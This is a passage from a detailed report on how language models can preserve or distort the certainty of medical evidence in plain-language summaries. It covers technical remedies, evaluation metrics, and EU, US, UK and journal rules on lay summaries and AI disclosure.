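A trial focused on certainty would not have to be much larger than HIET-1. Suppose 70% of readers of human-written summaries can identify the strength of the evidence, and researchers want to rule out a drop of more than 10 percentage points on that question. With 80% power and one answer from each reader, the standard formula gives about 330 people per group. HIET-1 had about 230 per group, and each person answered the question for three reviews.

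## Methods for keeping certainty intact

An editor can take steps to preserve a summary's certainty ratings before the model writes, while it writes and after it finishes. Researchers have tested several methods, mostly on related tasks such as rewriting hospital notes and seldom on findings with GRADE ratings.

### Giving the model the table

The simplest proposal is to give the model a review's summary of findings table as well as its abstract. The model then doesn't have to work out effect sizes and certainty ratings from prose.

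The evidence that adding the table helps is indirect. In the protocol for HIET-1, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, the researchers planned to give the model the full text of short reviews and to prioritise the abstract, main results and conclusions of longer ones. They withheld the published plain language summary. They prepared every AI-assisted summary under the same plan, so the trial cannot show whether the table makes a difference. In the Danish study, GPT-4o had only the abstracts and did worst at describing the limitations of the evidence. A table might have helped, but the study did not test that.

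Lin and colleagues put trial results and pooled estimates into structured tables before their agents rated the evidence. But the agents were producing ratings rather than passing existing ones on to patients.

A table also introduces a new risk, that the model could attach one outcome's rating to another. In the ear-infection review, for example, it could describe the side effects with the high certainty given to the evidence on pain relief. Giving the model one row at a time should reduce this risk.

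A single trial's report usually has no such table. CISCRP (2025), a US non-profit that explains clinical research to the public, published advice from a working group on using AI for lay summaries of trials. The group warns that data taken only from a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov may have gaps.

### Fixing the certainty sentence by rule

A simple program can look up the standard phrase for a finding in GRADE's grid. The model then writes only the text around it. For free cataract surgery, the program would assemble the sentence from these parts:

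| Part | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| People | The review's question | In low- and middle-income countries, |
| Treatment and comparison | Heading of the table | making cataract surgery free instead of low-cost |
| Effect and certainty | An important increase, rated low | may increase |
| Outcome | Row of the table | the number of people who have it. |

The model could explain what a cataract is and describe the trial in rural China, but it could not change the words "may increase". Reviewers would still have to set the thresholds for effect size, and an unrated finding would need a different template. Some review authors already apply such a rule by hand, as in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*.

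The rule is easy to automate, but combining a fixed sentence with a model-written summary is still a proposal. The model might also change the sentence. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models' quotations from guidelines matched the original text, allowing for small formatting differences and marked cuts. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched, as did 97% of GPT-5.4's, but only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 66% of GPT-4.1 mini's did. It would therefore be safer for the program to insert the sentence after the model has finished, or at least to check that it is unchanged.

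Fixing the wording of one sentence does not stop a model from overstating certainty elsewhere in the summary. It could keep "may increase" in the results but write "Free surgery gets more people treated" as the heading. The heading and key messages need the same rule, and someone has to check the rest of the text for claims about the effect.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a model's finished answer so that its hedges match a separate measure of confidence. Across several models and benchmarks, this worked better than prompting. The researchers note that the result can only be as good as the confidence measure, and their most robust measure requires sampling many answers from the model. If reviewers have already rated the certainty of the evidence, their rating could replace that measure, though the researchers did not test this.

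### If readers misunderstand the standard sentences

The main objection to fixed wording is that patients may not understand the phrase it preserves. In the American experiment on glasses and COVID-19, only about one reader in five identified the level of certainty when "may" was the main clue. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that people differ substantially in how much confidence they read into the same hedge. Readers will therefore interpret "may" differently even if a program uses it every time.

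This is a good argument against relying on GRADE's sentences but a weaker one against using fixed wording, because the program stores the rating, "low", separately from the phrase it prints. A publisher could replace "may increase" with a plainer statement, such as "we are not very confident that it increases", and use it in every summary. If researchers find a better phrase in a later trial, the publisher only has to change one entry in the grid.

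Letting the model choose its own words would not solve the problem. It would also make the wording harder to test in a trial than four fixed phrases, because the model may produce a different phrase for each patient.

The replacements are not very good yet. Even with the plain wording about glasses, most American readers misjudged the level of certainty. The experiment also tested that wording mainly on one low-certainty benefit. A publisher would need phrases for all four levels of certainty and would need to retest them in each language, since a translation of "may" can sound weaker or stronger than the original.

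### Instructions and settings

Detailed prompts help, but they do not fix the problem. Du and colleagues ran their test on hospital documents with a basic prompt and with a guarded one. The guarded prompt prohibited new facts and interpretations, and told the model not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". These are the results for the conditions that the models kept:

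| Task and model | Right level, basic | Right level, guarded | Stated as definite, basic | Stated as definite, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 43% | 45% | 40% |
| Patient version, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| Patient version, gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| Clinician summary, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 63% | 42% | 25% |
| Clinician summary, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 63% | 38% | 24% |
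| Clinician summary, gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 56% | 38% | 29% |

The guarded prompt helped every model on both tasks, but least with the text for patients, where the models still got the level of certainty wrong more than half the time. The scoring could explain part of this gap. The researchers' list of phrases for an absent condition includes "no evidence of" but not everyday equivalents such as "you don't have", so some good plain-language rewrites may have counted as errors.

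By contrast, the general accuracy prompt that Peters and Chin-Yee tried made most models broaden their conclusions more often. Telling a model exactly what to preserve may work better than telling it to be accurate, but the two studies used different models, texts and measures. Zhang and colleagues also tried a specific instruction, telling models to quote support for every point in a claim. Most models improved somewhat, but many claims still went beyond their quotations.

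The guarded prompt prohibits turning doubt into certainty but not turning certainty into doubt. For rated evidence, the prompt could specify the word for each outcome, such as "probably" for one and "may" for another, but it would then be simpler and more reliable to have a program insert the words.

Lowering the temperature is not a dependable remedy, since the two studies that tested it point in opposite directions.

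### Training models to hedge

Developers can also train a model to hedge appropriately without needing special instructions. Most of this work matches hedges to the model's own confidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes linking hedges to numbers by averaging people's ratings of how confident each hedge sounds, then sorting the hedges into narrow bands of confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* reports that training a model to hedge gave better estimates of its confidence than several other methods did on a set of general-knowledge questions.

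But a model's confidence differs from the certainty of the evidence. A model that has read the review of probiotics could be almost sure that the trials found fewer cases of diarrhoea. If it based its hedging on that confidence, it would leave out "may".

Other researchers reward specific behaviour instead. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, a system writes a list of criteria for each medical conversation, using similar cases as examples. A second model then judges which criteria an answer meets, and the answer earns a reward:

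> reward = sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets

Desirable behaviour has a positive weight and unsafe or misleading behaviour a negative one. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, gradually learns to write answers that earn more. The researchers tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations from OpenAI:

| Training conversations | Hedging score | Communication quality |
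|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 57.5 |
| About 2,000 | 32.2 | 45.3 |
| About 8,000 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| About 28,000 | 43.8 | 42.1 |

The hedging score more than tripled, so this kind of training can change how a small model handles uncertainty. But communication quality fell, which would be a serious drawback in a text for patients. The hedging score may also overstate the method's benefit, because the system built its training criteria from examples in an easier part of the same benchmark. The conversations were consultations rather than summaries of rated evidence.

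Du and colleagues propose training models on their benchmark with rewards that account for uncertainty. For GRADE findings, the natural target is the reviewers' rating, since Tayebi Arasteh found that neither the grades models output nor their internal signals are a sound substitute. The reward would have to penalise understating certainty as well as overstating it.

### Automatic checks

One way to check a summary against its source is to have a judge model answer a list of questions about it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions on certainty, such as whether a summary omits hedges or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. Four of the six cover only overstatement. A checklist for rated evidence should also include a question on whether the summary makes a well-supported finding sound doubtful.

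A judge needs the right passage to compare with each claim. Zhang and colleagues had the models quote that passage exactly, but the quotations often covered only part of the claim. They fully supported only 37% of Claude Opus 5's claims. When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, it found full support for 85%. A claim can therefore fail this check because its quotation is too short, even when the guideline supports it.

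*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a claim from a paper's abstract or introduction, retrieves relevant evidence from the body of the paper, and scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), with a short explanation. This could catch an abstract that overstates the results, which comparison with the abstract misses.

To train the system, the researchers collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models scored the claims, first from the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews. Two human experts rated 30 of the claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

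The best trained model's scores differed from the reference scores by 0.15 on average. In a case study, the researchers wrote several versions of a claim about how a model's representations of sentences change during training, all based on the same evidence. A version beginning "our observations suggest" scored 0.1, while one using "formally prove" scored 0.85. The system can evidently detect a large exaggeration, but with an average error of 0.15 it may not reliably separate "probably" from "may".

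RIGOURATE has other limits as a check on patient information. Its developers have not tested it on medical papers, and its reference scores came from language models. It also has no score for understatement, so an overly cautious claim can look well stated. James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely. For a review with GRADE ratings, comparing the wording with the rating is more direct.

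### Sorting summaries by how conclusive they are

Checking the summary alone would take less work. In *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, Mijatović and colleagues tested whether models can sort summaries as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear. They defined a summary as conclusive if it gave a clear result from evidence of moderate or high quality, and as inconclusive if its result came from weaker evidence.

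One study trained two small language models, SciBERT and Longformer, on summaries published up to 2019. It then compared them with GPT-4o on 213 summaries from September 2024 to May 2025. GPT-4o received only the definitions. Two experts classified each summary, and a third settled disagreements.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% |
| Always answering "inconclusive" | 51.6% |
| Longformer | 44.1% |
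| SciBERT | 34.3% |

Both trained models did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. They had done better on older summaries, so they may have learned wording that Cochrane authors no longer use. The experts who labelled the two sets were also mostly different.

GPT-4o agreed with the final labels about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (kappa = 0.57 in both cases). That is a respectable result for a model that has since been superseded, but this level of agreement also shows that the task is hard. The researchers report that even people had difficulty consistently classifying phrases such as "may help" and "probably works".

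The study did not compare the summaries with the certainty ratings in their reviews, so it did not test whether they preserved certainty. An editor could add this check by flagging any summary that sounds conclusive when its review rated the certainty of the evidence as low. At 74% accuracy, however, GPT-4o would misclassify about 26 of every 100 summaries, and many of the flags would be wrong. The check would also miss a change from "probably reduces" to "reduces".

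### What human reviewers catch and miss

People can catch errors that matter, such as the wrong numbers that checkers corrected in HIET-1. Kabiri, Salehi-Pourmehr and Hajebrahimi (2026), in *From clinical guidelines to patients*, describe errors of certainty they found when ChatGPT simplified their own guideline on overactive bladder. The guideline reported weak evidence in favour of supplements, but ChatGPT wrote that supplements "are not recommended". It also turned a possible risk of dementia from one group of drugs into a statement that the drugs cause dementia.

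A reader could easily miss such errors. The team knew the guideline well, but the summary seemed surprisingly good to them at first, and they noticed the problems only on closer reading. They advise reviewers to check certainty, conditions and exceptions, the balance of benefits and harms, and whether the text leaves the choice to the patient. This is one team's experience with one guideline, so it can't show how often reviewers catch such errors.

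Reviewers also need to check specifically for changes in certainty. The HIET-1 team planned to stop revising a draft early if its readability scores changed by less than 5% between rounds. A draft could meet that condition even if its main finding was missing the word "may", and experts would have to catch the error in their later check.

Showing reviewers each claim beside its source probably helps. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators, who judged claims next to their quotations, agreed closely (kappa = 0.85), whereas the experts who classified whole Cochrane summaries agreed only moderately. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reviewer who sees "reduces" next to a row rated "low" certainty has much less to remember than one who reads the summary and the review separately.

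Sending only doubtful cases to a person saves time but can let errors through. In Lin and colleagues' system, an expert reviews a case only when the two agents disagree, so no expert sees it if both make the same mistake.

None of these studies planted certainty errors in summaries and counted how many of those errors reviewers found. Without that count, the fact that a human checked a summary does not show how safe it is.

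### Measuring how well certainty survives

To compare methods, an editor needs to count what happens to the ratings. Suppose a model summarises 100 statements with GRADE ratings (the numbers are invented). An assessor who knows the grid reads each summary and records the level of certainty it conveys. Seventy statements keep their level, 24 rise by one level and 6 fall by one:

> preservation = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

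> mean shift = (24 × 1 + 6 × (−1) + 70 × 0) ÷ 100 = +0.18 levels

Preservation shows how often the model gets the level right, and the mean shift shows whether its errors lean towards too much certainty or too little. Two other invented models show why both figures are necessary:

| Model | Same level | Up one | Down one | Preservation | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 24 | 6 | 70% | +0.18 |
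| B | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 0 |
| C | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82% | +0.18 |

Models A and B are wrong equally often, but A tends to make treatments sound better supported than they are, while B errs in both directions. Someone who saw only the mean shift would think that B made no errors and that A and C were equally good.

With 100 independent statements, the 95% confidence interval for model A's preservation is about 60% to 78%, and the interval for its mean shift is about +0.08 to +0.28. Its tendency to overstate certainty is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The starting levels also matter, because a rating that is already high cannot rise. If 50 of the statements started at high certainty, all 24 increases came from the other 50, and the model overstated almost half of the findings it could have overstated.

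A readability score shows neither figure. Removing "may" from the sentence about probiotics changes its Flesch-Kincaid grade by only 0.7, and replacing any other word could change it by the same amount.

Word overlap can be even more misleading. A common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The original sentence is "Probiotics may reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics":

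| Rewrite | Certainty | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Probiotics reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. | Two levels too high | 12 ÷ 13 = 0.92 |
| Fewer children may get diarrhoea with antibiotics if they also take probiotics. | Preserved | 6 ÷ 19 = 0.32 |

The sentence that overstates the evidence scores almost three times as high as the faithful one. The HIET-1 team planned to use this index to measure how much human experts had changed the model's drafts. An expert who restored a missing "may" would then seem to have changed almost nothing.

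More sophisticated similarity measures have the same weakness. Du and colleagues calculated BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words in two texts. In Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries for clinicians, the guarded prompt raised the share of conditions with the right level of uncertainty from 43% to 63%, but BERTScore rose only from 83% to 86%.

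## What regulators and research funders require

Rules on health information can impose separate duties to publish a plain language summary, to disclose that AI wrote a text, and to be accurate about how certain a finding is. A drug company could publish a summary on time, label it as AI-written and still change "may reduce" to "reduces". Recent laws and policies mostly deal with publication and disclosure. The duties of accuracy come mainly from older law on drug advertising and medical devices, which covers only some of what patients read.

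### Publishing the results of a trial

In the EU, the sponsor of a drug trial (the company or institution responsible for it) must publish a summary for laypeople. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), usually called the Clinical Trials Regulation, lists what the summary must contain. Its chapter *Start, end, temporary halt, and early termination of a clinical trial* gives sponsors one year from the end of the trial. The deadline is six months for trials in children and up to 30 months for early trials that are not meant to treat anyone, according to ECRIN's *Summaries of clinical trial results for laypersons* (2017). The regulation came into full effect on 31 January 2022 and binds both commercial and non-commercial sponsors, as the European research and industry bodies EFGCP and EFPIA (2022) note.

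Sponsors must publish "irrespective of the outcome", which should reduce publication bias. A rule like this would have made public at least a summary of each unpublished antidepressant trial. But the regulation covers only trials of medicines, so it does not require lay summaries of observational studies or systematic reviews.

Each trial needs two summaries, a technical one and a lay one. The regulation asks for different things in each:

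| | Technical summary | Lay summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Every endpoint in the protocol, with statistical analyses | "Overall results" |
| Harms | Serious and non-serious adverse events | Adverse reactions and how often they occurred |
| Limitations | Sources of potential bias and imprecision, and caveats | Not listed |
| Comments on the outcome | Not listed | Required |
| Declaration that the information is accurate | Required | Not listed |

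The law requires sponsors to tell experts about bias and imprecision, which are two of the five reasons for lowering a GRADE certainty rating, but it doesn't require them to include either in the lay summary for patients. Sponsors could still mention these limitations there when they comment on the outcome, and many probably do.

*Good Lay Summary Practice*, a guide adopted by the European Commission's expert group on clinical trials in July 2021, partly fills this gap (Oakes, *New guide to clinical trial lay summaries available for EU sponsors*, 2021). According to CenterWatch's *EC Walks Sponsors Through Trial Lay Summaries* (2021), the guide recommends that sponsors use their comments on the outcome to describe the most significant limitations and to state whether the results apply only to a specific population. Sponsors who follow this advice would also avoid some scope inflation. But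 the advice is voluntary. The guide's introduction, reprinted in Citeline's *浅谈简明语言摘要* (2024), reserves "must" for legal requirements and uses "should" for optional recommendations.

Sponsors can also copy older template sentences from the EU expert group on clinical trials' *Summaries of Clinical Trial Results for Laypersons* (2018). Some are good, such as the one for the earliest trials, which states that the trial did not test whether the drug improves health. Another, for a drug that lowers eye pressure, explains that high pressure could mean faster loss of vision, so readers can work out that the researchers measured pressure and not sight.

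Other templates misstate certainty. When a difference is not statistically significant, the expert group suggests telling readers that it is "likely to be by chance rather than a difference caused by the treatment". This is a common misreading of significance tests. A non-significant result means that chance could explain the difference, not that it probably does. Under this template, parents would read that the gap in the probiotics trials was probably due to chance, whereas the reviewers concluded that probiotics may help.

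The template for non-inferiority trials errs in the other direction. It describes a new insulin as "not different or at least not worse" than the standard one, which leaves out the margin of inferiority that such trials allow. Under the expert group's own definition, printed beside the example, the new drug can work less well. A model told to follow official wording would reproduce both mistakes.

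The UK has had a somewhat similar policy since April 2026, according to Clinical Leader's *How Plain Language Summaries Created Under EU CTR Can Help Shape NIH Policy*. The Health Research Authority's *Writing a plain language (lay) summary of your research findings* recommends *Good Lay Summary Practice*, among other resources, to British researchers.

### The NIH draft

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, has proposed a similar duty for the medical researchers it funds. The draft policy, published on 27 August 2026 in NIH's *Request for Information* (2026), would cover all clinical research with any NIH funding, including observational studies, which the EU regulation leaves out. Researchers would have to send a plain-language summary to the people who took part, though not to the general public.

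For a clinical trial, the deadline would be one year after researchers collected the last data on the main outcome, or the date results are due on ClinicalTrials.gov, whichever is later. Other outside researchers would have until the end of their funding period, and could send participants a progress update if the analysis was unfinished. Researchers could ask for an exception, normally before enrolling anyone. After a breach, NIH could add conditions to the grant or end it, and could also consider the breach in later funding decisions.

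The draft goes further than the EU's list by defining "summary level study results" as an overview that includes the study's "limitations", along with its objective, conduct, key findings, relevance and potential implications. Researchers would have to share results that fit this definition, so a summary without limitations would not comply with the policy.

Enforcing that could be difficult, because the draft does not explain which limitations count. Researchers would only have to confirm to NIH that they had shared the results or an update, and the draft describes no check on the content. It also defines plain language as free of "unnecessary words", but does not say that "may" and "probably" are necessary. NIH's web page on the policy, *Return of Research Results*, describes these summaries as covering objectives, methodology and findings, but does not mention limitations.

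The draft doesn't mention AI or a certainty rating. Leaving out the rating is defensible, because researchers would be judging their own work. Leaving out AI is harder to defend, because NIH asked the public for "low burden approaches" to writing the summaries, and the obvious one is to have a language model draft them.

The policy is not yet in force. Comments closed on 26 October 2026, and in late November NIH still described the text as a draft, with this phase of work due to run until early 2027. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so researchers will not have to comply before mid-2027. NIH is also considering extra guidance and has asked which elements are most important, so it could still add advice on certainty.

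### Voluntary advice on using AI

The most detailed advice on AI in lay summaries comes from the CISCRP working group, which had members from more than 15 organisations, including drug companies. Edwards (2025) presents it as a voluntary supplement to *Good Lay Summary Practice*. The group recommends that medical writers and health literacy specialists revise every AI draft before a separate quality check and final approval. Edwards cites a 2023 case in which large numbers of AI-generated lay summaries went online without proper human oversight and were removed after people raised serious concerns about their accuracy.

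The group also recommends telling readers how much of the work AI did and who checked it, even if there was little human review. One sample statement says that AI wrote the first draft and that medical professionals then reviewed, revised and approved it "to ensure accuracy". Such a statement is useful if the reviewers compared the draft with its source. If they only corrected its style, the statement could make an overstated finding more convincing.

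The advice on prompts has the same weakness. A sample prompt instructs the model to mention the study's limitations, which is better than leaving them out. But it also instructs the model to state that the results may not apply to all patients. That is true of almost any treatment, however strong the evidence, so including it in every summary cannot help readers tell strong evidence from weak.

In the same prompt, the group asks for "a compassionate and encouraging tone", although it warns elsewhere that models can produce promotional language. A longer version adds the heading "What does this mean for me?", although one trial is seldom enough to answer that question. The group's quality checklist covers facts, statistics, misleading statements and oversimplification, but has no item on whether the wording matches the strength of the evidence.

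### Disclosing that AI wrote the text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. They must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" (quoted in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that the deployer is the hospital or company, not the employee who typed the prompt.

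This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, caused some confusion about the date. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the amendment postponed only the separate duty in Article 50(2) for providers to mark their AI systems' output, and only for systems already on the market. That extension ended on 2 December 2026. The marks are mainly for software to detect, so they would not warn a patient reading the text.

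Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* includes public health among matters of public interest, so a plain language summary of research on a common treatment would probably count if it were posted on a public website. A message to one patient would not, because it is not published to inform the public. Article 50 separately requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

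Article 50(4) exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A sponsor would normally qualify if its medical writers check each lay summary and it takes responsibility for the result. Edwards quotes the duty without this exception, so a company that relied on the working group's advice alone might think the law requires a label on every AI-assisted summary.

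California has a narrower law, Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information. They must include instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated the message. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Neither is required if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

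The California law defines clinical information as information about a patient's health status. A general leaflet on what trials of a heart drug found is probably outside the law because it is not about any patient's health status. The same text in a message about a patient's own heart disease is probably covered, since the message as a whole is about that patient. The AI Act, by contrast, covers the leaflet if a hospital publishes it but does not cover the private message.

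Both laws waive the notice when a person has reviewed the text, but neither requires the reviewer to check whether it expresses the same certainty as the source. Nobody has measured how many changes in certainty reviewers catch, so a patient can infer little from a missing notice about whether the text kept the source's "may". A patient can infer little from a notice either, because AI-written text can be faithful to the source.

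### When accuracy is a legal duty

Medical device law can require software to work safely, but only if the software counts as a device. In the US, it does if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice themselves. That exclusion does not cover software that advises patients, who usually can't check the basis for the advice.

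The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not treat software for general patient education as a medical device. A program that rewrites Cochrane reviews in plain language would normally count as patient education, but one that recommends that a patient start a particular drug, based on their test results, would probably be a device.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also considers the maker's intended purpose for a product. In 2023 it took the view that a language model developed or adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be a medical device, while a general-purpose model whose maker claims no medical use is unlikely to be one. A model with a disclaimer may still be a medical device if the maker's advertising promotes a medical use.

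The maker of a device must have evidence that it is safe and performs as intended, and how much evidence depends on the risk. Neither country specifically requires a device to convey a GRADE rating. But it would be hard to argue that a tool meant to help patients choose a treatment performs as intended if it tends to drop "may" from findings.

Of the rules in this section, those on drug advertising come closest to prohibiting claims that are stronger than the evidence. FDA regulations prohibit prescription drug advertisements from suggesting that a drug is more effective than "substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience" has shown. They also require advertisements to present a fair balance of benefits and risks. A sponsor may not claim in promotional material that an investigational drug is safe or effective for the use being studied.

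Substantial evidence is a standard for approving drugs and does not correspond to a GRADE level. A drug can meet it even if a GRADE panel would rate the certainty of the evidence as moderate, perhaps because the trials measured blood test results instead of survival. The company might then lawfully advertise that the drug "reduces" an outcome, even though the faithful wording is "probably reduces".

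The EU and the UK go further by banning advertisements for prescription medicines to the public. Any drug advertising they do allow must be objective and must not exaggerate what the medicine does. A lay summary of a trial is not an advertisement merely because it names a drug, but it could become one if a company used it to promote sales. The EU expert group tells sponsors to leave promotional content out of lay summaries.

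### One overstated summary from three providers

Take the invented heart drug again, which on the evidence of six trials "may" bring an important reduction in hospital admissions. A language model rewrites this for a patient:

> This drug brings an important reduction in hospital admissions.

The sentence is two levels too certain. Suppose that a hospital sends it to a patient in a message about their heart disease, the drug's manufacturer puts it on a public web page to promote the drug, and a general chatbot produces it when the patient pastes in the review. Nobody has checked it. This is how the rules would probably apply, if each provider operates where the rule is in force:

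| Rule | Hospital's message | Company's web page | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU lay summaries of trials (in force) | Does not apply | Does not apply, because the page is not a summary of one trial | Does not apply |
| NIH summaries for participants (draft) | Would not apply | Would not apply | Would not apply |
| EU label for published AI text (in force) | Does not apply to a private message | Label required | Does not apply to a private answer |
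| California notice (in force) | Notice required | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Medical device law (in force) | Only if the software has a medical purpose | Only if the software has a medical purpose | Unlikely if the maker claims no medical use |
| Drug advertising law (in force) | Normally does not apply | Applies | Normally does not apply |

Only the company is clearly subject to a rule about what the sentence claims. In the US, the FDA could object if the company lacked substantial evidence for an important reduction. In the EU and the UK, if the drug is available only on prescription, the company should not advertise it to the public, even with "may" restored.

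The hospital in California would have to put a notice at the top of its message but could leave the sentence unchanged. If a doctor then read the message, missed the problem and approved it, the hospital could remove the notice, and the patient would receive the same error with less warning. Malpractice and informed consent law may still give the patient a claim, but usually only after harm has occurred, and the patient would have to show that the wrong information contributed to it.

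The chatbot's maker has the fewest duties, even though a doctor or editor may not see the answer before the patient does. In the EU, the maker must ensure that patients know the answer comes from AI, but someone who has just opened a chatbot already knows this. If the maker marketed the chatbot for choosing treatments, medical device law could apply to the same answer.

If the hospital or the company had sponsored one of the six trials in the EU, it would also have to publish a lay summary of that trial. The lay summary could lawfully omit the flaws that led the reviewers to lower their rating, as long as the technical summary listed them. Both summaries go into the same public database, but a patient who wanted to know how far to trust the result would have to open the technical one, which is written for experts.

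## What medical journals and Cochrane require

Medical journals generally ask for more disclosure of AI use than the law does. In the EU and California, a publisher or clinic can often omit its AI notice once a person has reviewed the text. Journals usually expect authors both to review AI-written text and to declare it. Few of these rules address the certainty of the evidence. Cochrane's rules on certainty are the most detailed, mainly because it tells authors how to word certainty whether or not they use AI.

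### What the editors' committee recommends

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. In January 2026, it expanded its advice on AI into a new section (ICMJE, 2026). The committee tells authors not to list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* holds humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of anything AI helps to produce, and asks them to disclose "which tool was used, and for what purpose".

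According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask authors whether they used AI when they submit an article. Those who did should explain how in both the cover letter, which only the journal sees, and the appropriate section of the article. Failure to disclose AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

The duty of accuracy ought to cover certainty, because an author who lets a model change "may reduce" to "reduces" publishes an inaccurate sentence. But ICMJE warns authors only that AI output can be "incorrect, incomplete, or biased". It does not mention qualifiers, certainty ratings or plain language summaries in its rules for authors who use AI. An author could check the treatment, the numbers and the direction of the effect, fail to notice that the model had removed "may", and sincerely declare the text accurate.

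The committee also says that editors should not upload a submitted manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly agree. A journal whose own staff use AI to prepare a patient page for the day of publication would therefore need a secure system or the authors' permission.

### How journals' policies differ

Two surveys of specialist journals show how much editors agree about AI. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* covers 97 journals that mention AI in their guidelines, and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 84.

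| Policy | Neurology journals | Endocrinology journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit AI authorship | 100% | 93% |
| Require authors to disclose AI use | 99% | 94% |
| Allow AI in writing the manuscript | 96% | 76% |
| Allow AI to generate content | 79% | 26% |
| Prohibit AI from generating content | 16% | 45% |
| Do not state a rule on generating content | 4% | 29% |

Nearly all journals in both fields require disclosure, but they differ on whether to allow generated content. This matters for plain language summaries because a model that drafts one from an abstract arguably does both things in the table. It rewords findings the authors have already written up, which resembles help with writing, but it also produces a new text. If a journal allows help with writing but prohibits generated content, an author could reasonably be unsure whether AI may draft the summary.

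Policies also change quickly. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of what journal editors expect, notes that some general medical journals discouraged AI content in 2023 but anticipated it by 2024.

Some journals follow the committee's wording closely. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, the policy of the Canadian medical journal BCMJ, tells authors to describe their use of AI in the cover letter and acknowledgements. Readers can find the disclosure in the acknowledgements, but a patient who sees only a summary or patient page probably will not.

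### Cochrane's template

Cochrane requires a plain language summary with every review, as Ágústsdóttir and colleagues note. In July 2026, its handbook only "strongly encouraged" authors to use the template for the summary (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026). *Reporting the review*, the same part of the handbook, also tells authors to keep caveats and conclusions consistent across the review, the abstract and the summary, so that readers of any version reach the same overall understanding. This comes close to requiring authors to preserve the certainty of the evidence, whether a person or a language model writes the summary.

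According to the handbook, authors should include the GRADE rating for each result in the abstract, which also helps anyone who gives a model only the abstract.

*Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, January 2022) limits the summary to between 400 and 850 words. The summary begins with two or three key messages, which may be all that some people read, and has a later section headed "What are the limitations of the evidence?" The guidance tells authors to give a sense of the quality of the evidence in the key messages and not to recommend for or against a treatment.

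Authors should not write "low-certainty evidence", because readers told Cochrane that they found such terms hard to understand. Instead, the guidance combines GRADE's standard verbs and qualifiers with a plain statement of confidence:

| GRADE rating | Suggested statement in the limitations section |
|---|---|
| High | We are confident that … |
| Moderate | We are moderately confident in the evidence because … |
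| Low | We have little confidence in the evidence because … |
| Very low | We are not confident in the evidence because … |

For the trials of probiotics in children over five, a summary that follows the guidance could read:

> Probiotics may reduce the number of children who get diarrhoea while taking antibiotics. We have little confidence in the evidence because many children dropped out of the studies, and the studies were too small to give a precise result.

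This preserves the rating, and the second sentence explains what "may" means. It also gives the reasons for doubt, which GRADE's standard sentences leave out. Patients may still not be able to tell "little confidence" from "not confident", since most American readers misjudged the level of certainty even with similar plain wording about glasses.

The template's suggested wording for risk of bias begins with the possibility that people knew which treatment they were getting. The main fault in the probiotics trials was that children dropped out, so a model that copied this wording could give parents a false reason for a correct rating.

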